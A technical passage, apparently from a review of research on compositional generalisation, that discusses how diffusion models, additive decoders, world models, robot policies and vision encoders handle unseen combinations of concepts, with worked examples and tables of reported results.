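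The training data don't explain the 0.32 on "square right of circle and triangle above circle". The rules treat the three shapes alike, so three of the other four combinations should occur by accident just as often as this one. The fourth, with all three shapes in a row, should be rarer (about 8% before excluding overlaps). This makes it more likely that the joint search for embeddings and weights went wrong.

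The shapes do not meet the condition for ordinary sampling. "Square right of circle" and "triangle above circle" both involve the circle's position, so their coordinates do not fall into separate groups. Measuring the positions of the square and the triangle from the circle brings them closer to separating. But this change of coordinates is not a rotation or reflection, and Bradley and colleagues' guarantee for ordinary samplers covers only those, because they leave Gaussian noise unchanged. Some sampling error is therefore likely even with perfect embeddings, though it seems to do little harm here, given the 0.90.

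"Circle" has a different problem under the same formula. If the program placed all the shapes at random and kept an arrangement when its label was true, then p(c | x) depends only on which relations hold in x. Two arrangements with the same relations are therefore equally likely under any weighted combination of the twelve training concepts, even if one is evenly spaced and the other is lopsided. A learned embedding for "circle" would have to change the prediction in a way that no such combination can.

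"Diagonal" also differs from a simple sum of familiar concepts. Under the training rule, a square that is both right of and above the triangle is at most its own radius away in each direction, so the centres are at most 1.41 times that radius apart. Treated as discs, the shapes overlap unless the triangle's radius is less than about 0.41 of the square's. Few training arrangements can have met this requirement. The high accuracy on diagonals therefore suggests that the embeddings learned something beyond the product of the two relations, although the looser scoring rule also accepted shapes further apart.

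### Training the sum directly

Instead of training a denoiser on one concept at a time and adding its outputs later, a developer can train the sum. Wang and colleagues did this in their work on finding objects in images. Their combined prediction is simply

Σₖ ε̂(xₜ, cₖ)

where cₖ holds the two coordinates of object k. There is no background term. For each training image, the program adds the outputs for all the objects in it and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of the total. Wang and colleagues chose this because the errors of separately trained denoisers can accumulate when their outputs are added.

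It also removes the mismatch that Du and colleagues described, at least for the numbers of objects in the training data, because training fits the sum to the score of the noisy scene at every noise level. The mismatch could return in scenes with more objects than that.

The background may cause errors because the terms' predictions of its noise must add up to the whole. If each term were computed without information about the number of objects, and images with three, four and five objects were equally common, the best compromise would be for each term to predict 24% of the noise. The total would be 72% with three objects, 96% with four and 120% with five, but 192% with eight. The network can do better because it receives the whole noisy image, which may indicate how many objects there are. In the examples that Wang and colleagues plotted, the denoising error was lowest at the correct number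 of objects, which suggests that the network avoids the largest of these errors. Their method uses the same comparison to decide how many objects an image contains.

They trained the model on 50,000 CLEVR images with three to five objects, then tested it on other CLEVR images, some with three to five objects and some with six to eight. An object counted as found if the mean squared error of its coordinates was below 0.002, roughly four pixels in an image 64 pixels wide.

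| Method | Found, 3–5 objects | Found, 6–8 objects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 2.9% | 2.4 |
| Slot Attention | 80.4% | 53.3% | 27.1 |
| DINOSAUR | 82.5% | 59.0% | 23.5 |
| Generative Classifier | 82.2% | 58.7% | 23.5 |
| Summed denoiser, one start | 72.8% | 68.0% | 4.8 |
| Summed denoiser, 20 starts | 94.7% | 85.3% | 9.4 |

ResNet-50, a standard image network, predicted all the coordinates at once. Slot Attention and DINOSAUR represent each object in a scene as a separate vector. The Generative Classifier is the closest comparison because it also looks for the conditions under which a diffusion model best explains the image, but it does not build the model from separate parts.

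The summed denoiser lost far less accuracy than the other methods that worked at all. When it searched from only one starting point, it did worse than the Generative Classifier on familiar numbers of objects but better on larger ones. Its advantage in crowded scenes therefore does not depend on repeating the search.

With five or more starts, the accuracy gap between familiar and crowded scenes stayed between 8.5 and 10.5 points. Accuracy on crowded scenes was still rising slightly at the end, from 84.3% to 85.3%, but accuracy on familiar scenes rose too. The remaining gap probably comes from the model, or from crowded scenes being harder to search.

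The advantage was smaller when the appearance of the parts changed instead of their number. Wang and colleagues trained a model on photographs of women to recognise black hair, glasses and a smile, and tested it on photographs of men. The share of images on which it got all three attributes right fell from 80.8% to 65.6%, a drop of 15.2 points, compared with 17.4 for ResNet-50 (from 79.6% to 62.2%). Adding terms helps when an image contains more objects of a familiar kind, but each term must still detect its concept in unfamiliar faces.

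These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training the sum, but that training is not always necessary. In one of the experiments, Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion without further training to identify which two of three animals (dog, cat and rabbit) appeared in each of 70 photographs. Adding the predictions for two separate prompts gave 87.3% accuracy, against 70.4% for a single prompt that named both animals.

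All of these tasks also avoid the sampling problem, because the image is given and the method only has to measure how well each set of concepts explains it. A model that can find eight objects in an image may therefore still be unable to draw eight.

The sum also treats objects as independent given the image, so it ignores interactions between them. Wang and colleagues suggest training extra terms for these interactions and adding them to the sum. This might help with the shadows and hidden objects that spoiled Bradley and colleagues' most crowded scenes, but the training images would have to include objects close enough together to interact.

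## What training data settle about concepts never seen

Every rule for combining concepts relies on an assumption about how the concepts interact, and the training data are not enough to verify that assumption for combinations they lack. Two generators can produce identical outputs for every training input but different outputs for other inputs. Their training losses are equal, so neither longer training nor more examples of the same kinds can show which one is right.

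Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, give a condition under which this problem disappears. Suppose a list of factors z describes each example, such as the animal in a picture and its background, and a generator f turns the factors into data. Let Z_train be the combinations in the training data, and let Z_new be the unseen combinations of values that each occurred there. The training data settle the unseen combinations if f belongs to a class of generators in which, for any two members f¹ and f²,

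f¹ = f² on Z_train implies f¹ = f² on Z_new

The full condition also allows the two generators to order or encode the factors differently. The class of all smooth, invertible generators is too large to meet this condition. A model that gets unseen combinations right therefore relies on some narrower assumption, which either its designers built in or its training happened to favour.

### A table with one missing cell

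The smallest example has two factors with two values each. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, imagine training images that show a peacock without rice, rice without a peacock, or neither, but never a peacock with rice. To see what the data settle, let a single number stand for each kind of image, such as the brightness of one pixel:

| | No rice | Rice |
|---|---|---|
| No peacock | 3 | 5 |
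| Peacock | 4 | ? |

If the generator is additive, a peacock adds the same amount with or without rice, so the missing value is 4 + 5 − 3 = 6. If the effects multiply, it is 4 × 5/3, or about 6.67. An unrestricted generator has the form

3 + 1·(peacock) + 2·(rice) + d·(peacock and rice)

This fits the three known cells for every value of d, so the missing value is 6 + d and could be anything.

The composition rule for diffusion models is additive in the same way. With two concepts and both composition weights at 1, the prediction is ε̂(xₜ, c₁) + ε̂(xₜ, c₂) − ε̂(xₜ, ∅), which is the same arithmetic as 4 + 5 − 3. In the shapes study, no training label names two relations at once, so the training loss never measures whether this sum is right.

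### Rules that determine unseen combinations

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved a result for additive generators, which have the form

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

Each zₖ is a group of factors, such as the position of one object. Changing z₁ has the same effect whatever z₂ is, so a model can learn the effect of a z₁ value from the training examples that contain it and reuse it with other values of z₂. The theorem covers a harder problem than the table, because the model receives only images and has to discover the factors itself. The theorem requires that the model reconstruct the training images perfectly and that the component functions be sufficiently nonlinear. The training support, the set of inputs that can occur in training, must also form a solid, connected region. The table's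 separate cells don't meet this last condition, so the table only illustrates the idea.

One experiment compared an additive model with an ordinary one on images of two balls that move up and down. The training set had no image with both balls in the upper half. The additive model could still draw such images, but the ordinary one could not. On these images, the rank correlation between the learned and true heights averaged about 0.90 for the additive model and 0.74 for the ordinary one. But an additive model cannot represent one ball hiding another, because the pixels where they overlap are not the sum of the two balls' separate images.

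Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allowed objects to hide each other by assuming that the way they combine is known:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂), …)

Each function φₖ draws one object, and C combines the drawings, for example by pasting the first on top of the second. The model has C built in and learns only the φₖ. If it matches the training data exactly, it is also right for every unseen combination of object values, as long as two main conditions hold. Each object must have taken all its values somewhere in the training data, and the training images must together show every part of each object. If the front object always covers the same part of the one behind it, the data don't determine what that part looks like.

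In the experiments, the model received the horizontal position, vertical position, type, size and colour of each of two simple shapes and had to draw the image. In the main test, one shape stayed at a standard setting while the other varied. The table gives R² over all combinations. An R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average image.

| Training data | Model | R², all combinations |
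|---|---|---|
| One shape varies at a time | Ordinary network | −0.50 |
| One shape varies at a time | C built in | 0.95 |
| The same, with some positions missing | C built in | 0.90 |
| The two shapes always nearly alike, so one hides parts of the other | C built in | 0.59 |

The ordinary network fitted the training combinations almost as well as the other model (0.948 against 0.957), so its failure could not be predicted from its training results. In the third row the average fell only slightly, but the errors were concentrated exactly at the missing positions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a version with transparent drawings violated the second condition and still reached 0.98.

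Objects can also affect each other in ways that the designers do not know in advance. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, kept the additive terms and added a polynomial in the factors of different objects:

f(z) = Σₖ fₖ(zₖ) + Σ_α c_α z^α, with total degree at most n

Each z^α is a product of factors, and c_α is its coefficient. With n = 1 the generator is additive. With n = 2 one factor can change the effect of another, but only in proportion to the first factor's value. A model of this kind that has already separated the objects correctly on the training data has been proved to generalise to unseen combinations for n up to 2, and is conjectured to do so for higher n.

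The proof works because the values of a fixed-degree polynomial on a small region determine it everywhere. Suppose two factors range from 0 to 1 but never both exceed 0.5 in training, and let f(z₁, z₂) be the output. Let f(0, 0) = 1, f(0.4, 0) = 2, f(0, 0.4) = 3 and f(0.4, 0.4) = 4.8. An additive rule would give f(0.4, 0.4) = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, so the interaction contributes 0.8. If the interaction has the form c·z₁z₂, then c = 0.8/0.16 = 5. If f(1, 0) = 4 and f(0, 1) = 6, the unseen value f(1, 1) is 4 + 6 − 1 + 5 = 14, compared with 9 under the additive rule.

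The richer rule needs more data. The table with three known cells cannot determine c, because neither factor has an intermediate value. The answer also still depends on the assumption. An interaction that begins only when both factors exceed 0.5 would leave no trace in the training data, and the model would miss it completely. The theorem requires the learned model to keep the polynomial form outside the training data too. Brady and colleagues tested whether a transformer separates objects in familiar images, so their experiments do not show whether a trained network meets this requirement. (The 2026 paper argues that it is much easier to impose on a decoder, which draws images, than on an encoder, which interprets them.)

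Kong and colleagues do not assume a specific formula for the interaction. In their model, broad concepts such as "peacock" control narrower ones such as "beak" and "tail", which interact to form the image. A model can handle an unseen combination if, for every variable in this hierarchy, the training data contain the values of the variables that directly control it. Different training examples can supply different parts, so a model could learn how a beak picks up rice from images of chickens and what the tail looks like from images of peacocks.

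This explains how people can imagine a peacock eating rice, but the explanation relies on additional data about chickens. The three known cells of the table alone still don't determine the missing one. The condition is easiest to meet when each variable depends on few others, because fewer values then have to occur together.

### Whether "circle" is a combination

All four results assume that every value in the new combination occurred somewhere in the training data. They do not cover an unseen concept value unless it can be expressed as a combination of values that did occur, and whether it can depends on the choice of factors.

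If the factors are the twelve training relations, "circle" is not a combination of them, because none of them specifies the spacing.

If the factors are the 21 numbers that describe an arrangement, each number in a correct "circle" lies within the range of the training data. But the concept is a rule about which arrangements belong together, and knowing that each number is within range does not determine that rule.

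The most promising factors are the three distances between the shapes, each of which the concept "circle" fixes at about 2.9 units. If the training data had included concepts such as "circle 2.9 from square" for every pair of shapes, "circle" would be an unseen combination of three familiar concepts. But no training description includes distance, so training did not push the generator to learn an input that controls it.

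The five demonstrations supply the missing rule only to the search for a new embedding, not to the generator. The generator was trained with twelve concept embeddings and the empty one, so the training loss constrains its behaviour at only thirteen points in the embedding space. Its behaviour at any other embedding, including every new one that inversion finds, depends on the network's architecture and on how training happened to adjust its parameters.

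The same is true of the diagonals, which scored well without any more support from the twelve labels. A network can therefore succeed on a concept that the training data don't settle, but whether it does depends on what it does by default.

### What networks do outside their training data

For simple networks, part of that default behaviour is predictable. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) studied fully connected networks with ReLU activations. Outside the training range, their predictions soon followed a straight line along any direction from the origin, and straight lines fitted to these predictions always had an R² above 0.99. The paper also proves this for an idealised two-layer network with infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Along each direction, the slope of that network's predictions approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks like 1/t,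 where t is the distance from the origin.

Such a network, having learned x² between −1 and 1, might continue past x = 1 with the slope x² has there, which is 2. It would then predict 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3, where the correct answer is 9. The networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

The networks did much better when the target was linear, but only if the training data surrounded the origin. If one coordinate was constant in training, or always positive, the errors were much larger. A little data would be enough to determine a function known to be linear, but the network can represent many other functions and needs examples in every direction to rule them out.

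A network's activation function affects how it extrapolates by default. Networks with tanh activations extrapolated tanh functions well when the training range was wide enough, but did badly on other functions. Graph networks could handle larger graphs than those in training when their designers built the task's nonlinear steps into the architecture or the input. In both cases, the networks extrapolated correctly because they matched the task.

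Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern for images and text. As inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards a constant that was close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. If 70% of the training images show dogs and 30% show cats, for example, that best prediction is a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat".

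They tested this on eight datasets with three loss functions, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The score was the average probability the classifier gave that a test example came from the test set, where 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. They then measured how far the main network's predictions were from the constant. Across datasets, there was a clear trend for predictions to be closer to the constant when the test set was less familiar.

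In the networks Kang and colleagues examined, the later layers respond strongly to combinations of features common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs contain less of these combinations, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The remaining signal comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues computed the output that the biases alone would produce, it was close to the best constant prediction.

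Designers can choose rewards so that a network tends to decline to answer when an input is unfamiliar. In one set of experiments, a network predicted a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Guessing blindly among ten equally common labels would earn an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant choice is to decline, and the network tended towards it on unfamiliar inputs. This tendency towards the best constant choice did not hold for adversarial inputs, which contain small changes designed to cause errors, and Kang and colleagues could not say exactly when to rely on it.

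Xu and colleagues found outputs that keep rising in a straight line, while Kang and colleagues found a drift towards a constant, but the two studies moved their inputs in different ways. Xu and colleagues moved the input increasingly far from the origin. Apart from the effect of its biases, a ReLU network's output grows in proportion to the size of its input, so the signal cannot fade. Kang and colleagues rotated images, added noise or changed their style, which makes the pattern unfamiliar without making the input values much larger.

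Both patterns could affect inversion. An overlong embedding resembles the inputs that Xu and colleagues tested, while an embedding of normal length in an unfamiliar direction resembles those that Kang and colleagues tested. A denoiser that ignores the embedding does best by making the unconditional prediction. If an unfamiliar embedding had little effect, the generator would produce arrangements common in its training data, and the search would have only a weak gradient to follow. This is a conjecture for diffusion models, because both studies tested networks that predict labels or numbers.

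### When the data settle the answer but training misses it

Even when an assumption leaves only one possible answer, a network may not learn to use that assumption. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, September 2026) tested this with artificial worlds of 1,024 states. An action moves the world from one state to another, and each world follows a hidden rule. In one world, "right" always undoes "left", so if the training data show that "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2. Detkov and Thomson removed 10% of one action's transitions from the training data, choosing only transitions that can be worked out from the rule and the remaining data.

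Two networks learned from the same two-step paths in different ways. The first, trained in the usual way, predicted each state from the previous states and actions. The second received the starting state and the actions but not the state in between, so it had to compute the effect of the first action before applying the second. Both networks then had to predict single missing transitions.

The usual training found fewer than 1% of the missing transitions for three kinds of rule: one action undoes another, the order of two actions does not matter, and one action equals two others in succession. Hiding the intermediate state raised the share to 96%. The data and the rules were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training objective.

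Across the worlds and architectures tested, 64% of the wrong answers from networks trained in the usual way matched what would have happened if the two actions were identical. The networks had fallen back on this simple rule even though their training data contradicted it at almost every state.

A linear model shows how two different solutions can fit the training data equally well. The model represents state s by a vector xₛ and action a by a matrix Mₐ, and a matrix U turns their product into a prediction, UMₐxₛ. Replacing every Mₐ with GMₐ and U with UG⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, doesn't change any one-step prediction, so the loss stays the same too. The vector that an action produces therefore need not match the one that represents the resulting state. Training the model to predict two steps ahead without showing it the intermediate state removes much of this freedom, because the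 second action's matrix is then applied to the output of the first.

Neither method learned the rule that repeating one action several times returns to the start. Accuracy fell from 95% when a missing transition required one step of inference to 49% when it required two, although training on longer paths helped with transitions that needed more steps. The gain carried over to language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on articles that left out the intermediate person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", they inferred an average of 81% of the missing relationships that follow from combining two relations, compared with none when the articles named that person.

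For the shapes, the denoiser may therefore fail even on a concept that can be rewritten as a combination, because training never required it to combine two relations.

### Turning an unseen value into an unseen combination

Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, introduced the method that Ousherovitch and Wang later built on, in which a value outside the training range becomes a known example plus a known difference. They called it transductive, because it predicts the answer for a new input by comparing it with a training example. The method works as follows:

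1. Take pairs of training inputs x and x′, and train a network to predict the answer for x from x′ and the difference x − x′.
2. For a new input, choose a training example x′, called the anchor, such that the difference from it is close to one that occurred between training inputs.
3. Give the network the anchor and the difference.

Suppose the training inputs run from 20 to 40 and the new input is 45. With 35 as the anchor, the difference is 10. The network has received 35 as an anchor and 10 as a difference, but never both together, because their sum is outside the training range. The problem now has a missing cell again:

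| Anchor | Difference 0 | Difference 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | h(25) | h(35) |
| 35 | h(35) | h(45) = ? |

Here h is the function to learn. An additive rule gives h(45) = 2h(35) − h(25), which continues a straight line. A multiplicative rule gives h(45) = h(35)²/h(25), which continues an exponential curve. Rewriting inputs as anchors and differences still requires an assumption, but the assumption is now about how the two combine instead of about distant inputs.

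Netanyahu and colleagues chose a generalisation of the multiplicative rule, in which one network turns the difference into p numbers, another turns the anchor into p numbers, and the prediction is the sum of their products. For a sine wave, two products are enough:

sin(x′ + Δ) = sin x′ cos Δ + cos x′ sin Δ

The theorem bounds the average squared error on new inputs by the training error times κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴), where κ measures how well the training pairs cover the rest of the table, M is the largest possible output, and σ² measures how strongly the weakest of the p components varies in the training data. The bound holds only if the training error is already small and the true function has the assumed form.

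In experiments, the method extrapolated periodic functions accurately but did much worse on polynomials. The number of products cannot fully explain this difference, since a polynomial of degree k needs only k + 1 of them. Perhaps some of the products vary too little within the training range to be learned precisely, which would make σ small and the bound weak.

When a simulated robot had to push an object to unfamiliar goals, the average final distance from the goal was 0.02 with this method and 0.26 with an ordinary network. Anchors and differences without the sum of products gave 0.16, so most of the improvement came from the rule for combining them. When the robot only had to reach a goal with its hand, a plain linear model did as well as this method (0.007 for both).

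The method can extrapolate beyond the training range by at most the width of that range. If training inputs run from 20 to 40, no two differ by more than 20, so the method can reach 60 but not 70. It also requires a representation in which subtraction is meaningful. Horizontal positions can be subtracted, but it is unclear what to subtract from "circle".

### A bound with three terms

Robot tasks make it possible to measure how much of the table a training set has to cover. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, split the cost of moving from training tasks to new ones into three parts. An instruction l has several components, such as an object and a container. Let lᵢ be one of them and l_rest the others. Let z be the robot's situation, a its action, p the distribution of the training data and q that of the test data. If the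 loss is always between 0 and M, then the difference between the average test loss and the average training loss is at most M(A + B + C), where

- A = ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖₁
- B = the average over lᵢ of ‖q(l_rest | lᵢ) − p(l_rest | lᵢ)‖₁
- C = the average over l of ‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖₁

The bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is between 0 and 2. The averages are over the training distribution. In the proof, the probability of an example is the product of three factors, p(lᵢ), p(l_rest | lᵢ) and p(z, a | l). Replacing the test version of each factor with the training version, one factor at a time, changes the average loss by at most M times the corresponding distance at each step.

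A corresponds to unseen concept values and B to unseen combinations. If the test uses only a new object, A is at its maximum of 2, and only new training data can reduce it. C covers changes in what the robot encounters and does under the same instruction.

The bound is more useful for classifying failures than for predicting their size. Suppose there are four objects and four containers, the training data pair each object with one container, and the test uses all 16 pairs equally often. Then A is 0 and B is 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5. The difference in loss cannot exceed M, so a bound of 1.5M gives no information. With two containers per object, or eight pairs, B is 1 and the bound is still uninformative. Yet in the experiments, training on about eight of the 16 tasks gave success rates close to those from training on all 16. Nothing in the bound except M depends on the network, so the bound cannot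 explain why one network generalises and another does not.

The main experiment had 64 simulated tasks, in which a robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers, then press one of four buttons. When Wang and colleagues trained the robot on four tasks that included each object, container and button once, its success rate on the other tasks was 0.4%.

The robot practised every movement in these four tasks but could not learn from them which word in the instruction controlled which movement. The first object always came with the first container and the first button, so a robot that chose the object by the button's name would match all the training data. One demonstration of each of the 64 tasks then raised success on the other 60 to 54.7%. Those tasks were no longer unseen, so this result shows how few demonstrations can supply the missing information, not how well the robot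 generalises without it.

Better-chosen training tasks made the extra demonstrations unnecessary. Sixteen tasks can include every pairing of object and container, object and button, and container and button exactly once. After training on such a set, the robot succeeded in 78.2% of attempts on the 48 unseen tasks, compared with an overall success rate of 78.6% after training on all 64 tasks.

Sixteen tasks can cover every pair of values and still be too few to determine how the values in a pair interact. For each output, an additive rule over three components with four values each has 10 unknown numbers, which sixteen tasks can determine. A rule that also allows arbitrary interactions between pairs of components has 37, which is too many. The sixteen tasks probably worked so well because the three components hardly depend on one another.

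In another task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the right place for the first object depended on a later part of the instruction. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 but reduced the number of combinations of first object and second container from 12 to 4. Success on unseen tasks fell, and the robot more often put the first object into the container meant for the second.

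They also tried giving the robot only the part of the instruction for the current step, which removes B from the bound. This helped when the steps were independent, even with few training tasks. But in the task with two containers, the robot wasn't given the name of the second container while it was placing the first object, so no amount of training data could have taught it to avoid that container.

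## How large the drop is in vision models, and what reduces it

Image recognition allows larger tests than the shapes or the robot tasks, because researchers can hold back chosen combinations from tens of thousands of images and measure how far accuracy falls on them. The drop ranges from almost none of the accuracy to almost all of it, even with the same network and very similar images.

### Three ways of splitting the same images

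Brady and colleagues used 43,520 computer-drawn images of animals, with 32 kinds of animal, five colours or textures, and ten backgrounds. They split these images into training and test sets in three ways. Each test set contained one kind of combination that was missing from its training set: an animal and a background (a penguin in a desert), an animal and a colour or texture (a blue elephant), or two animals (a rhinoceros and a caribou).

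The networks were encoders that turned each image into three vectors, ideally one for each of the two animals and one for the background. Some learned from labelled images, while others learned without labels by rebuilding each training image from its vectors. An image counted as correct only if a simple classifier could identify both animals and the background from the vectors.

| Unseen combination | Training images | Slot Attention, with labels | Transformer, with labels | Transformer, without labels |
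|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 11,520 | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 27,520 | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Two animals | 21,760 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

Every encoder scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations. The first split had 32,000 test images, so an accuracy of 0.002% means fewer than one correct image per run on average.

Brady and colleagues attribute the good results on pairs of animals to the layout of the images. The animals never overlap, so an encoder can recognise each one from its own patch of pixels. But an animal always covers part of the background, and a new texture changes the pixels that identify the animal.

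The size of the training set suggests why the score on backgrounds is so low. The training images make up 26% of the total, close to the quarter we would expect if each background appeared with only half of the animals in training, since each image contains two animals. An encoder could then learn that a desert rules out a penguin. Every test image would contain at least one animal excluded by such a rule, so an encoder that followed it would always be wrong. Random guessing would score about 0.02%, which is higher than the score of either encoder trained with labels.

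The same kind of rule was available for pairs of animals, because half of the images were missing from that training set too, but it did little harm there. This supports the explanation based on overlap. But the splits also differ in other ways. The texture split had more than twice as many training images as the background split, and texture was not one of the three labels, so the encoder had to recognise a blue elephant but not name its colour. A cleaner test would keep the share of missing combinations fixed and vary only how much the objects overlap.

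### Why a decoder is easier to constrain than an encoder

The reason Brady and colleagues give for preferring a decoder, which turns vectors into an image, is easiest to see with an additive generator. If zₖ and zₗ are factors of two different objects, an additive decoder f satisfies

∂²f/∂zₖ∂zₗ = 0

Under this condition, the effect of changing one object does not depend on the other. It is the same for all combinations, including those missing from the training data. A designer can enforce it through the architecture or with a penalty in the loss.

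A small example shows why this is difficult for an encoder. Suppose a decoder draws three pixels from two factors:

x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂, x₃ = z₁ + z₂

To recover z₁, an encoder can return x₁, or x₃ − x₂, or

x₁ + h(x)(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

for any function h. All of these are correct for every image that the decoder can draw, because the last bracket is then zero. But their derivatives differ, so no simple condition on the derivatives separates correct encoders from incorrect ones.

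Brady and colleagues prove more generally that, when images have many more pixels than factors, a correct encoder can have almost any first and second derivatives at a given image. These derivatives follow a rule only along the surface formed by all possible images, and a designer doesn't know the shape of that surface where the training data have gaps.

The theorem covers only what designers can impose in advance, so an encoder might still learn the right behaviour from more data. Accuracy on unseen backgrounds rose when Brady and colleagues started from encoders pretrained on other images, and it rose further with larger pretraining collections. The trend was weaker for textures. Some of the gain may have come from encoders having already seen similar combinations, since a large collection of web images can include a penguin in a desert. The pretrained encoders also differed in architecture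 and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data.

### Replay and search

Brady and colleagues also improved accuracy without any new images, using the decoder from the version trained without labels. Their first method, replay, works as follows:

1. Encode the training images and shuffle the resulting vectors between images, so that a penguin's vector can end up with a desert's.
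2. Let the decoder draw these new combinations.
3. Train the encoder to recover the vectors from the drawings.

Replay raised accuracy on unseen backgrounds from 7.9% to 83.4%. It could not be used for textures because a single vector encoded both the animal and its texture.

The second method, search, is a form of inversion. It starts from the encoder's output for a test image and adjusts the vectors by gradient descent until the decoder's reconstruction matches the image. Search improved accuracy on textures and, after replay, raised it further on backgrounds. Part of the improvement may come from an extra penalty that favoured vectors the classifier could label confidently. Search is also slow, taking about five seconds per image (750 steps of 215 milliseconds for each batch of 32).

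The results only partly support the theory. When Brady and colleagues replaced the constrained decoder with a more flexible one, replay still reached 78.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from replay, which has its own built-in assumption that any animal can appear on any background. Some structure in the decoder still mattered, since search helped much less when the decoder received one undivided vector instead of separate vectors for the animals and the background.

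### More images or more combinations

A developer collecting more training data can add more images of the same combinations or images of new ones. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately. They took two concepts, such as colour and shape, with n values each, giving n² possible combinations. Each value occurred in k of the training combinations. They then tested whether ResNet-50, an image network, could identify both values in images of the remaining combinations.

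When each concept had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the network was almost perfect on the six combinations it had seen. On the three it had not seen, accuracy fell by 27 to 95 points. For handwritten digits in colours they had not been paired with in training, accuracy at recognising the digit fell by about 78 points. But at least one concept in every dataset lost only 3 to 17 points, so the network had usually learned one of the two concepts fairly well. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test set.

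Training on four times as many images hardly helped, and the gap stayed at 60 to 80 points. But each value in this experiment occurred in only one combination. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, the labels "red" and "circle" always appear together, and no number of such images can show which label refers to the colour. The experiment shows that more images can't make up for a complete lack of variety, but it is weaker evidence about training sets in which each colour comes with several shapes.

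More combinations helped a great deal:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| Below about 10% | No better than guessing |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | Over 90% on most datasets |

Uselis and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the networks' internal features, using images of every combination. When the networks had originally been trained on about a quarter of the combinations, the new classifiers identified both concepts almost perfectly. The features contained the necessary information, but the original classifier misclassified them when the combination was new.

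### Features that add up

In the networks trained on most of the combinations, the features became nearly additive. The vector for a red triangle was close to the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "triangle".

When features are exactly additive, a classifier needs very few combinations. Suppose the training data show red circles and squares, green squares and triangles, and blue triangles and circles. The vector for the missing red triangle is then

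red square − green square + green triangle

Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough for a classifier to get all the others right, provided the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, this is 200 of the 10,000 combinations, or 2%.

However, their networks developed additive features only after training on most of the grid. The 2% is therefore useful mainly when a network already has additive features. Uselis and colleagues tested whether large pretrained networks have them, using two combinations per value. On each dataset, the best network exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one concept, but no network was reliable for every concept. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, did best on shapes.

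In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask which features a network must have if it handles unseen combinations well. Under their demanding standard, a linear classifier trained on any permitted subset of combinations must be right on all combinations, and different subsets must lead to the same predictions. For concepts with two values and classifiers trained by gradient descent with a standard loss, they prove that the features must be additive and that the directions for different concepts must be at right angles.

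A calculation in two dimensions shows why additive features are not enough. Place the images at these points:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Square | (0.6, 1) | (1.6, 1) |

The features are additive because blue always adds (1, 0) and square always adds (0.6, 1), but these directions are not at right angles. Suppose the training data contain every combination except the red square. Gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Here that boundary is the vertical line at 0.5, halfway between the red circle and the blue circle. The red square has a first coordinate of 0.6, so the classifier labels it blue. If square had added (0, 1) instead, the red square would have been at (0, 1), on the correct side.

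Uselis and colleagues then measured how close pretrained networks come to this ideal. An additive formula explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant features, compared with 12% to 42% for a network with random parameters. They also measured the absolute cosine between directions, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are parallel. It averaged 0.09 to 0.12 between different concepts and 0.53 to 0.55 between values of the same concept. In the random network, the average between different concepts was 0.32.

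Networks with more additive features were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This held on all three main datasets and for training sets containing 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although the relationship flattened where most networks were nearly perfect. This is a correlation among existing networks, so a third factor, such as better pretraining, could cause both. A network can also classify every combination correctly without additive features. Uselis and colleagues constructed a case where the additive formula explained only 32% of the variation. The theorem excludes this case only because of its strict requirement that every permitted training set lead to the same predictions.

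### How often a concept occurs in the training data

Web-scale training sets leave out most combinations of concepts. Uselis and colleagues counted how often adjective-noun pairs occur in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, and found that most never do. Rare or missing pairs include "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

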